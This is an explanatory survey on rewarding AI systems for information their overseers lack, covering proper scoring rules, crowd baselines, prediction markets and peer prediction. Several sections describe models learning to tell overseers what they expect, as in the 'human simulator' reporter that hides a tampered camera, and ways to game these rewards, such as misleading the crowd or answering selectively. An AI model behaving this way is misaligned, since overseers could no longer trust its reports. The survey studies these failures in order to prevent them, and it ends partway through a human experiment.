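# Rewarding AI systems for information their overseers did not already have

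## What an overseer lacks, and how a reward could pay for it

Developers train many AI systems by reward. The system produces an answer, an overseer grades it, and a training algorithm makes answers like the well-graded ones more likely. The overseer may be one person, a group, or a weaker model that stands in for people. This method works while the overseer knows the subject well enough to recognise a correct answer. An overseer who knows less than the system can reward only what looks correct, and a system trained on those grades learns to repeat what the overseer already believes.

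Several lines of work in economics, statistics and machine learning suggest a different reward, based on what an answer adds to a baseline. The baseline is whatever counts as known or believed before the AI answers, such as a crowd's forecast, the answers of other models, or the overseer's own beliefs. How such rewards affect a model is an open question. They might bring out knowledge that the model had but was not reporting, but they might also teach it to disagree just to earn the reward.

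### Why the truth earns less than the expected answer

Suppose an overseer asks a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions and awards a point whenever the answer the model reports matches the overseer's own view. The model knows every answer, and the overseer is right about 950 of them. A model that reports the truth scores 950, while one that reports what the overseer will believe scores 1,000. The two policies give identical answers on the 950 questions the overseer gets right, so grading more questions like those does nothing to separate them. On the other 50, the reward favors the model that reports what the overseer will believe. An overseer that made no mistakes would reward both policies equally.

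The economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studied this problem in firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective judgement. In the basic model, as the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants to estimate some number, an employee can work to get a good estimate, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the number than these two estimates, the boss can reward the employee only for landing close to hers. An employee who can guess her estimate then has a reason to shift his report toward it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) adds that the boss cannot fully recover the employee's private signal, the evidence she cannot observe directly, because his report mixes it with his guess about her view. Prendergast also found that a firm may do best to forgo incentive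 pay so that its workers stay honest. Chatbots show a similar behaviour, called sycophancy, when they change an answer to fit the view a user has expressed.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into a theorem. It distinguishes truthfulness, which is stating what is so, from honesty, which is stating what one believes most probable, so an honest model can be wrong. The paper's evaluator also acts in good faith, giving a reward of 1 to an answer that matches its own best guess and 0 to any other. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn, every "robustly capable" model ends up reporting the evaluator's guess. To be robustly capable, a model must find the highest-reward policy under every possible change of circumstances, which no real system does. The theorem therefore establishes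 the direction in which the reward pushes models, but not how far any particular model has moved.

Sometimes overseers cannot see the relevant fact. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators, watching on video, sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand holding it and gave positive feedback. Better cameras would help in that case. In other cases the overseer sees everything but cannot interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser-ranging data to a human operator. Both have the same points in space, but only the drone's software can work out shapes and distances from them, so better cameras would not help the operator.

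### The tampered camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They ask how to train a model to tell its overseers what it knows about events they cannot observe. Here, a model "knows" a fact if its predictions depend on that fact, whether or not its answers mention it.

Their running example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and locks. One component predicts what the security camera will show after a sequence of actions, people judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a search procedure picks actions whose footage they would approve. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. A sequence can produce good footage by keeping the diamond safe, or by tampering with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a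 thief has taken the real one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens. To predict the footage correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but the people watching see only a diamond.

The obvious remedy is to ask the model. The developers add a second output, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on simple break-ins, where people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts what the model has worked out about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its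 answer. Both give the same answers in every simple case, but when the camera has a photograph over its lens, the translator reports a theft while the simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

According to Astral Codex Ten, a single wrong label in the training answers is enough to favour the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces it. Christiano and colleagues agree that any systematic error favours the simulator, but argue that a learning process already inclined toward the honest reporter could tolerate a small error rate. If it needed 10,000 examples, for instance, it could tolerate a rate well below one in 10,000. They worry more that the simulator and the honest reporter fit flawless answers equally well, so training does not favour honesty even without errors. Friedl and colleagues also prove that error-free feedback on a model's behaviour cannot by itself guarantee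 an honest model. Proposed remedies include rewarding reporters that respond to what is happening behind an unchanged camera image, which earned an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, and training a model under many grades of oversight, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

An overseer with a reliable checker can reward correctness directly. For example, the program Lean verifies every step of a formal proof and accepts or rejects it regardless of what mathematicians expected. In 2026 it did this for AI-written proofs about long-standing open problems. But most questions put to AI systems, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a summary left out something important, have no such checker. For these, the overseer needs a reward that depends on something other than its own opinion of the answer.

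### Paying for honest probabilities

The easiest case is a forecast, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, because everyone can check it the next day. Even so, a natural payment rule can reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what actually happened. If she believes the chance of rain is 80% and reports that, her expected payment is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she instead claims to be certain of rain, it rises to 0.80.

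The log score fixes this by making the reward the logarithm of that probability. Logarithms of numbers below one are negative, so the highest possible reward is zero, which a forecaster gets by being certain and right. The table shows the expected reward, in natural logarithms, for a forecaster who actually believes the probability is 80%.

| Reported chance of rain | Expected payment, proportional rule | Expected log score |
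|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Raising the forecast from 90% to 99% adds 0.10 to the score if it rains but subtracts 2.30 if it stays dry, because the probability left for dry weather falls from a tenth to a hundredth. At odds of four to one for rain, the change lowers the expected score. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a score of *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). The slope of this expression is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is below *p*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *q* is above *p*. The expected score is therefore highest only when the forecaster reports the honest probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare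 and Ziegel, 2025) traces the result for the log score to a 1952 paper by Good. It writes scores as penalties, which only flips the sign.

The Brier score is the best known of the other strictly proper scores. It penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome, and its loss is never infinite. The schemes for rewarding AI systems rely on the logarithmic score because logarithms are also used to measure information.

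### Information gain and mutual information

Suppose the overseer initially gives rain a 50% chance, which earns a log score of ln 0.5 = −0.69 whether or not it rains. After reading the forecaster's report, the overseer raises the chance to 80%. If it rains, the score is ln 0.8 = −0.22, an improvement of 0.47. If it stays dry, the score is ln 0.2 = −1.61, which is 0.92 worse than before. A report's information gain is the change in log score that comes from seeing it, and on a single day this can be negative through bad luck alone. If it does rain on four out of five days when the forecaster says 80%, the gain averages 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19.

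Let the forecaster say 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half, with equal reliability. The average gain over all days is then also 0.19, and this average is the mutual information between her reports and the weather. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, prove the general statement. If *Y* is the thing to predict, *X* the report and *Z* what the overseer knew already, then

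E[ ln P(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − ln P(*Y* | *Z*) ] = I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*),

where E denotes an average and the right-hand side is the mutual information between report and outcome given the overseer's prior knowledge. *Z* is the baseline, and it matters a great deal. Imagine a second forecaster who copies the first one's reports. She is exactly as accurate. To an overseer who has already read the original, she is worth nothing, because 80% stays at 80%.

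The same mathematics explains why misreporting tends to lower the reward of the person who does it. If the forecaster swaps her 80% and 20% on a randomly chosen quarter of days, an overseer who knows her habits can treat a report of 80% as only a 65% chance of rain, and the mutual information falls from 0.19 to 0.05. Kong and Schoenebeck rely on the data processing inequality, a general law that scrambling a signal can never add information about something else. But a forecaster who swaps the two numbers every day loses nothing, since a reader who has noticed can swap them back. Kong and Schoenebeck show that in some settings, no scheme that works without knowing the respondents' initial probabilities can pay strictly more for truthful reports than for a consistent relabelling of this kind. A payment for information therefore needs something else to tie the model's words to their ordinary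 meaning.

### Truthful equilibrium

When no outcome will ever settle the question, the overseer can compare a report with that of a peer, another person or model that answered the same question. Rewarding reports for matching discourages honesty when the reporter expects her peer to disagree. Miller and colleagues describe a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller of excellent reputation. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if her reward depends on agreeing with him, she will keep the bad experience to herself, even though her report would be more useful than his.

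Miller and colleagues designed a payment that avoids this. They proved that it makes truthful reporting an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent expects to gain by misreporting while the others report truthfully. This is the usual standard in the field, but it is a weaker guarantee than the one the log score gives a weather forecaster. Her best report is the honest one whatever other forecasters do, because they do not affect the rain. A respondent whose payment depends on peers has a reason to be honest only if she expects them to be honest. The definition also allows all the buyers to settle on some other habit, such as writing "good" every time.

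### Rarity, movement and information

Proposals to reward "new" or "surprising" answers can mean different things. An answer might get a higher reward when few others gave it, when it changes the overseer's mind, or when it gives the overseer information that improves its predictions of something real.

A courtroom example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, taken from the economics of persuasion, shows how the three differ. A judge must rule on 100 defendants and wants as many correct verdicts as possible. She knows that exactly 30 are guilty, but not which ones. Without more information, she considers each defendant 30% likely to be guilty, so she acquits them all. The prosecutor knows who the guilty are. If he names them, she convicts those 30. Suppose he instead adds 29 innocent people, picked at random, and truthfully tells her that 30 of these 59 are guilty. Each person on the list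 is now 51% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 59.

To include rarity, the example uses ten prosecutors who have all read the same files. Some of them submit 50 names drawn at random and say so. In the last column, the judge's probability for each defendant is scored separately.

| What the prosecutor hands over | Do others hand over the same list? | Verdicts changed | Correct verdicts | Average information gain |
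|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 names drawn by lot | almost never | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| The 30 guilty and 29 innocent | almost never | 59 | 71 | 0.20 |
| The 30 guilty | yes, everyone who names only the guilty | 30 | 100 | 0.61 |

A reward for rarity scores the lottery list and the padded list equally and ranks the honest list last. A reward for movement scores the padded list almost twice as high as the honest one, although the padded list helps the judge reach one additional correct verdict out of a possible 30. Only the reward for information ranks the honest list first.

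The judge in this story is also unusually careful, in that she believes exactly what the evidence supports. A persuasive bad argument can raise a less careful overseer's probability from 20% to 70% for an event that then doesn't happen. The overseer's belief has changed a lot, but the information gain is −0.98.

Rarity is the easiest of the three to earn without knowing anything, since a model can give a contrarian answer, meaning one chosen because it differs from the baseline and not because the model's evidence supports it. Movement is harder to earn because it requires an argument. The overseer wants information, but that is the hardest to measure, because only someone who knows which defendants are guilty can fill in the last column of the table.

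### The parts of a scheme

Every scheme for rewarding AI systems in this way needs a baseline, a proxy for the truth, a score, and a rule that turns the score into training. The proxy matters most. It can be an outcome that arrives later, an answer the overseer has held back, or a peer's report. If it shares the overseer's mistakes, a model can earn its reward by predicting those mistakes, and the scheme again rewards the human simulator.

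Subtracting a fixed baseline from a forecaster's score changes how much an honest forecast earns, and whether giving one is worth the effort, but not which forecast is best. Waghmare and Ziegel note that adding an amount that depends only on the outcome to a score does not change the best report. In a market scoring rule, for example, each forecaster in a sequence earns her own score minus the previous forecaster's, so repeating the previous forecast earns exactly zero.

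The training rule can remove even that effect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the same amount from every score therefore doesn't affect the comparison. A baseline can still matter under GRPO if it includes what the overseer knew before reading the answers, because an answer that repeats this knowledge leaves the overseer's prediction unchanged. It can also matter through the choice of stand-in, if the model has to predict something that the baseline does not already reveal.

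## Paying for improvement on a crowd's forecast when the outcome becomes known

When an event will eventually settle a question, the overseer can use the outcome as the proxy for the truth and a crowd's forecast as the baseline. The forecast might come from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. Suppose the crowd gives the event probability *q* and an AI then reports *p*. Once the outcome is known, the AI earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome minus the logarithm of the probability the crowd gave to it. This is ln(*p*/*q*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it doesn't. An AI that repeats the crowd's forecast earns zero in either case.

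### Why faking a disagreement loses money

The table shows what an AI can expect when the crowd says 70%.

| AI believes | AI reports | Pay if it happens | Pay if it doesn't | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | +0.25 | −1.10 | +0.12 |
| 80% | 80% | +0.13 | −0.41 | +0.03 |
| 80% | 90% | +0.25 | −1.10 | −0.02 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | +0.25 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| 70% | 50% | −0.34 | +0.51 | −0.08 |

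An AI that believes 90% should report 90%. An AI that agrees with the crowd loses on average by reporting a higher or lower probability, and one that believes 80% turns a small expected gain into a small expected loss by exaggerating. The AI's report can't change the crowd's score, so subtracting that score leaves the honest report optimal, as it is under the log score alone. An honest AI never expects to lose, and it expects to earn more the further its belief is from the crowd's. But disagreement earns a reward on average only when it is sincere and the AI's confidence is warranted. An AI that sincerely believes 90% about events that happen 70% of the time loses 0.15 per question on average.

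### Markets and platforms that already pay this way

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, introduced the market scoring rule, which pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. A sponsor posts the first forecast, and anyone may then replace the current one. If the sponsor starts at 50%, one trader moves the forecast to 70% and another moves it to 90%, and the event happens, they earn 0.34 and 0.25. The total, 0.59, is what a single trader would have earned for moving the forecast from 50% to 90%. The sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade, and from a 50% start it can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Because each trader is paid relative to a forecast that already includes what earlier traders revealed, the second trader can expect to profit only if she knows something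 the first did not.

Forecasting platforms publish similar scores, and small differences in the baseline matter. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, describes two scores it has used. The older Relative score compares a forecaster's log score with that of the median of everyone else's predictions, while the newer Peer score averages the differences between her log score and each other forecaster's. Suppose two other people predict 50% and 90%, and a newcomer who knows nothing submits their median, 70%. Her Relative score is zero. Her Peer score, which Metaculus multiplies by 100, is +4 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't. It is positive in both cases because the average of several forecasts usually scores better than the typical forecast that went into it. Forecasters still do best under the Peer score by reporting honestly, but it also rewards copying, so Metaculus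 hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, instead subtracts the agent's squared error from that of the Polymarket price at the submission deadline, so an agent that copies the price scores zero.

### What breaks the guarantee

The argument for honesty assumes that the crowd's forecast, *q*, is fixed. Suppose an AI believes 90% and can first talk the crowd down from 70% to 50%, perhaps by publishing a misleading analysis. Its final report of 90% is still honest, but its expected reward rises from 0.12 to 0.37 because it made the crowd's forecast worse. In Hanson's market, the AI would lose an expected 0.25 by moving the forecast from 70% to 50% and gain an expected 0.37 by moving it up to 90%, for the same net 0.12 it would have earned by going straight to 90%. It does better only if other traders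 are misled by the first move and push the forecast further down before the AI moves it back up. An overseer can remove the problem by recording the crowd's forecast before the AI says anything, but if the forecast is recorded too early, the AI can earn a reward simply by reading newer news.

Letting the AI choose which questions to answer gives it another way to game the reward. Suppose the crowd says 70% on ten questions, while the AI believes 90% on one and 75% on the other nine. Answering all ten honestly earns an average of 0.017 per question, but answering only the first earns 0.116. An overseer who rewards the average over answered questions therefore teaches the AI to stay silent unless it strongly disagrees with the crowd. Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their scores and gives zero for a skipped question. An honest forecaster expects to score at least zero on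 every question, so under this rule she has no reason to skip any. The reward must also rise in proportion to the score, which it does not in contests that reward only the winner.

Missing outcomes distort reports when one answer is more likely to go missing than the other. Suppose the overseer always finds out when an event happens but only half the time when it doesn't, and gives no reward when the outcome is unknown. An AI that believes the event is 70% likely then does best by reporting 0.70/(0.70 + 0.15), or 82%. A related example is the Metaculus question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. It can resolve early only as a yes, so if scoring stopped at the resolution, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. Metaculus prevents this by counting the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zeros in the average score.

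### Using a late trader in place of the outcome

Some questions, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime, will never have a known outcome. For these, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) keeps Hanson's payment but replaces the outcome with the last trader's report. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and give their own probability. After each report the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If the last report is 80%, a trader who moved the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.17. The final few traders receive a flat fee, because nobody comes far enough after them to serve as a reference.

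The last trader has seen everyone's reports and has evidence of her own, so an earlier trader who reports honestly expects the last report to equal her own belief on average. But the last trader also reads the earlier trader's report, which lets the earlier trader influence the answer against which she is scored. She is tempted to exaggerate, since two confident forecasts that roughly agree earn more than two uncertain ones that agree exactly. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that enough later traders with independent evidence make this influence negligible, and they bound what remains. If each trader has a clue that is right 80% of the time, their formula implies that 21 later traders are enough to keep one trader's effect on the expected final report below one percentage point. If the clues are right 60% of the time, it takes 149 later traders.

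The proof assumes that traders are rational, do not mind risk and have a common prior, so they start from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they see. Their private signals must also be independent given the true answer, and each must carry some minimum of information without being conclusive. Ordinary prediction markets need the same independence to guarantee honesty. Under these conditions truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is uninformative. Everyone repeats the same number whatever their evidence, and traders earn zero because nobody improves on the previous report. In a third equilibrium all the traders swap the meanings of yes and no.

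For language models, independence is the condition most likely to fail. Models trained on much of the same text share mistakes, and a late model that shares an early model's mistake will reward it. There is also little evidence from human traders, and Srinivasan and colleagues name empirical tests as the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses the simpler idea of settling an ordinary market at its own closing price, and expresses doubt that it would work. In one case, researchers ran a market on whether scientific studies would replicate and paid out at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their pay, so this is weak evidence of how people behave when they know the results won't.

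### How AI forecasters compare with crowds

Market prices are a hard baseline to beat. Hanson cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to the results of US presidential elections than major opinion polls did in 451 of 591 cases. Until recently, AI systems also lagged well behind skilled people. Metaculus has repeatedly run contests between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although individual professionals still took the top four places.

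Some newer models have forecast more accurately than market prices. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compares 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, on events from the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, with the market price at the time of each forecast. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had lower squared errors than the market, by 0.008, 0.004 and 0.003, and all three confidence intervals exclude zero. Two versions of GPT-5.5 with different prompts did worse than the market, one of them significantly. Under the scheme, the first three models would have earned a positive reward and both versions of GPT-5.5 a negative one.

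A model's forecasts can be less accurate than the crowd's and still contain information that the crowd's lack. Suppose the crowd forecasts 70% on a large set of questions, when half of the events have an 80% chance and half have a 60% chance. A model can tell the two groups apart but exaggerates the difference, reporting 95% for the first and 45% for the second. Its average squared error is 0.2225, worse than the crowd's 0.21. But an overseer who moves the crowd's forecast 40% of the way towards the model's gets 80% and 60%, with an error of 0.20. If the reward were the model's improvement on the crowd in log score (using natural logs), the model would receive about −0.07 per question. If training taught it to report 80% and 60% itself, it would earn +0.02.

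Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found this pattern in 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. Each question already had a forecast from a market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. They asked four open models, from the gpt-oss and Llama families, for probabilities without letting them see that forecast or search for news. They then combined the forecasts, using weights fitted only on questions that had already resolved. The best model alone had a squared error 25% higher than the existing forecast's, but the combination was 3.35% better than the existing forecast (confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). In a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size, but its confidence interval included zero.

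The gains were largest where the crowd was weakest. Squared error fell by 0.0048 on the forecasting platform INFER and by 0.0037 on the play-money market Manifold, but by only 0.0004 on Polymarket, which could be due to chance. Across markets and crowds, the total weight on the models fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. When Tiwari and colleagues showed models the existing forecast before asking for theirs, the value of combining the two fell by about half. Hiding the existing forecast thus seems to preserve information in a model's answer, as Metaculus's hidden period is meant to do for people.

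A model can sometimes add information to the price even in a liquid market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a system that searches for news before forecasting. On liquid markets the system was somewhat less accurate than the price, but the best combination of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. The system's ability to search may explain part of the difference from Tiwari and colleagues' results, since their models had to answer from the question alone.

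### Trading profit is a different reward

Letting an AI trade and rewarding its profit can favor the less accurate forecaster. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives an example in which the true chance of an event is 60% and the market price is 50%. A forecaster who says 45% bets against the event and loses money on average. Another who says 90% bets on the event and makes money on average, even though 45% is closer to the true chance.

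Gu and colleagues split the expected profit from such bets into three parts. The first is the forecaster's score minus the market's, the second is a bonus for the distance between forecast and price, and the third is a deduction for the way large purchases drive the price up. For the forecaster who says 90%, when bets grow with the size of the disagreement and don't move the price, the first part is −0.16 and the second is +0.32, so he makes 0.16 even though his forecast was worse than the market's. In Hanson's market the deduction cancels the bonus, so profit equals the difference in scores. On an exchange with plenty of buyers and sellers, the price barely moves, so much of the bonus remains.

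The effect also appears in the data from simulated trades at historical prices, where one version of GPT-5.5 returned 16.8% on the money it staked. Its forecasts were less accurate than the market's, which reduced the return by 15.4 percentage points, but their distance from the market added 32.2. Rewarding profit would have reinforced those forecasts, while rewarding the difference in scores would have discouraged them.

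### Training on outcomes and on prices

Subtracting the crowd's score makes no difference under GRPO, because the method only compares answers to the same question. Results from ordinary training on outcomes therefore apply to this scheme.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search dated news articles and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, rewarding it for low squared error against the actual outcome. The events and articles came from *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an environment in which a model can research a past event without seeing later news. *AlphaBet* tested the model on 230 later events and measured its log score minus the crowd's, the payment described at the start of this section. The average was −0.73 before training, no better than giving every possible outcome the same probability, and −0.40 after. This means the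 probability the model gave to the actual outcome rose from about half of the crowd's to about two thirds, as a geometric average. Every other model in the comparison also scored below the crowd, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −0.36.

To find out what the training had changed, the team swapped the articles that the trained and untrained models had retrieved. The trained model's squared error was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's when both had the same articles, and 0.035 lower when neither had any. Giving various readers the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's reduced their error by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and comparatively little came from finding new evidence. The model could earn a higher reward without learning anything the crowd had missed, and it still lost points on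 average where it disagreed with the crowd.

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the spread of scores within the group. This division can remove the incentive to report honestly. If a model's sampled reports cluster around 70%, their scores vary about 2.3 times as much when the event does not happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore reduces how much the model learns from cases where the event does not happen, and its best report moves from 70% to about 84%. Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this result for questions with several possible answers. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened both squared error and log score, though the model picked the right outcome about as often as it did without the division.

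Other researchers train models on the market price. A single outcome is a noisy training signal, since an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning when a model is trained to match the price in a busy market. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe this as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. The bias is serious for an overseer who wants new information, because the model loses reward whenever it correctly departs from the price. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using prices only alongside outcomes, because a model trained on prices alone will struggle to surpass them.

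## Peer prediction: paying an answer for helping to predict another answer

When no outcome will ever be available to check an answer against, an overseer can use peer prediction, which rewards the answer according to how much it helps to predict another respondent's answer to the same question. Peer prediction does not require the long sequence of traders that a self-resolving market does, and one version works with a single question and three respondents.

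### From agreement to prediction

Miller and colleagues designed their scheme for people who rate products. The rating site assigns each rater a "reference rater" who has tried the same product. The site uses the rater's report of whether she liked the product to calculate how likely the reference rater is to have liked it. It pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to the reference rater's actual report.

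Their example has two equally common kinds of product. The better kind satisfies 85% of buyers and the worse kind 45%. A buyer who dislikes the product should conclude that it is probably the worse kind, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. Under the log score, an honest report makes the site predict 54%, which matches her own belief, and her expected score is −0.69. A false report would make the site predict 71% and lower her expected score to −0.75. She does best by being honest even though she expects the reference rater to disagree with her. She doesn't have to do these calculations if she trusts the site to do them correctly.

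But whoever runs the site has to know how common each kind of product is and how often each kind satisfies buyers. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these numbers from past ratings. An overseer who asks an AI system a new kind of question has no such history.

### The source, the target and the expert

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, get the missing probabilities from a third respondent. In their example, three friends watch a political debate. Alice, the expert, predicts whom Chloe will name as the winner. Alice then sees Bob's answer and predicts again. Bob is the source, Chloe is the target, and Bob earns

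log P(Chloe's answer | Bob's answer) − log P(Chloe's answer),

where both probabilities are Alice's. Alice earns a log score for each of her predictions, so she does best by giving honest probabilities. Chloe earns nothing for accuracy or honesty while she is the target. But as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* explains, respondents do not know whether they will be source or target, so Chloe has the same reason as Bob to give a useful answer.

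The baseline here is Alice's first prediction. Subtracting its score does not change Bob's best report, just as subtracting the crowd's score did not change a forecaster's. In a second version, Schoenebeck and Yu pay the difference to Chloe instead of Bob. The subtraction is essential in this version because without it, Chloe would do best by giving whichever answer Alice considered most likely. The Bayesian Truth Serum, an older scheme that also asks respondents to predict one another's answers, is related to this second version.

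*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts Bob's payment to language models and uses it to rank and train them. Several models answer a question, and another model, which can be much weaker, acts as the expert and supplies the probabilities. Each answer's score is the sum of its payments over all targets and experts.

Suppose two models, the source and the target, judge whether a summary is accurate. Each says "yes" half the time, and their honest judgements agree 80% of the time. The expert first gives each of the target's possible answers a 50% probability, then raises the probability of the answer the source gives to 80%. The source's reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the target gives the same answer, and ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, if it doesn't. The table shows the source's average reward when the target is honest.

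| What the source does | Pay if the expert expects honesty | Pay if the expert knows what the source does |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Reverses a random quarter of its answers | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Always says "yes" | −0.22 | 0 |
| Reverses every answer | −0.64 | 0.19 |

A contrarian source does worst in the middle column. Peer prediction therefore rewards a model for disagreeing with its peers only if the disagreement helps the expert predict their answers.

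### Why garbling an answer cannot raise its pay

Each payment equals the expert's information gain about the target's answer. When the expert reads the reports correctly, as in the last column of the table, the average payment is therefore the mutual information between report and answer. If *X* is the source's private signal and *Y* is the target's answer, an honest source earns I(*X*; *Y*) on average, which is 0.19 in the example.

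Now let the source report *X*′, a garbled version of its signal. It might reverse some answers at random or merge two categories into one. As long as it produces *X*′ from *X* alone, an expert who already knew *X* would learn nothing more about the target from *X*′. The information in the pair is therefore the same as the information in *X*, and it splits into two parts:

I(*X*; *Y*) = I(*X*, *X*′; *Y*) = I(*X*′; *Y*) + I(*X*; *Y* | *X*′).

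The last term is how much the expert would still learn from the original signal after seeing the garbled one. It can't be negative, so I(*X*′; *Y*) can't exceed I(*X*; *Y*), a result called the data processing inequality.

A source that garbles its answers without the expert's knowledge can lose a second time, because the expert misreads the report. A source that always says "yes" loses all 0.19 of the information and a further 0.22 for misleading the expert. One that reverses every answer loses no information but loses 0.83 for misleading the expert.

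The proof of the inequality requires the report to depend on the target's answer only through the signal the overseer wants. A source that has noticed something else about its peers can report that instead, and the proof then doesn't cover its pay.

### Answers that ignore the evidence

Honesty is an equilibrium in the original scheme for product raters, but it is also an equilibrium for every buyer to praise the product, whatever they thought of it. If all the buyers in the example above say that they liked the product, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. A buyer who reports her dislike when all the others praise the product scores −0.62, so she has no incentive to do so. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) changes the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium, but the site must still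 know all the probabilities in advance.

Subtracting the expert's first prediction removes the attraction without that knowledge. If the expert knows that everyone says "yes", it predicts "yes" with certainty before and after seeing the source's answer, so every source earns zero. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that with the log score, honest reporting gives the three respondents more in total than any other equilibrium, except those that only relabel the answers, such as "no" for "yes" and "yes" for "no", which give the same total.

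Schoenebeck and Yu regard relabelling as unnatural and point out that it takes as much effort as honesty. It is also less of a worry in a language model that already uses words in their ordinary sense. If the model moved from honesty to full reversal in small steps, its reward would fall from 0.19 to 0.05 at one-quarter reversal and to zero at one-half before rising again.

These proofs assume a common prior, which models trained on different data may not have. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool of participants and experts can make up for the lack of one. For two-answer questions like those in the example, if the models' probabilities differ by no more than about 8%, their formula requires more than 600 participants and as many experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Smaller pools may also work, but the theorem does not cover them.

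### An experiment with human players

People who face such payments look for the better-paid equilibrium. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, recruited 1,988 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for an online game. Players in groups of three or four took the role of children visiting a house on Halloween. At one kind of house 20% of the candies were M&M's, at the other kind 70%, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one candy and told a clown its type. The clown paid them according to how their claims compared. Each group played 20 or 30 rounds together. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. Each player received a dollar plus a bonus equal to their average pay per round.

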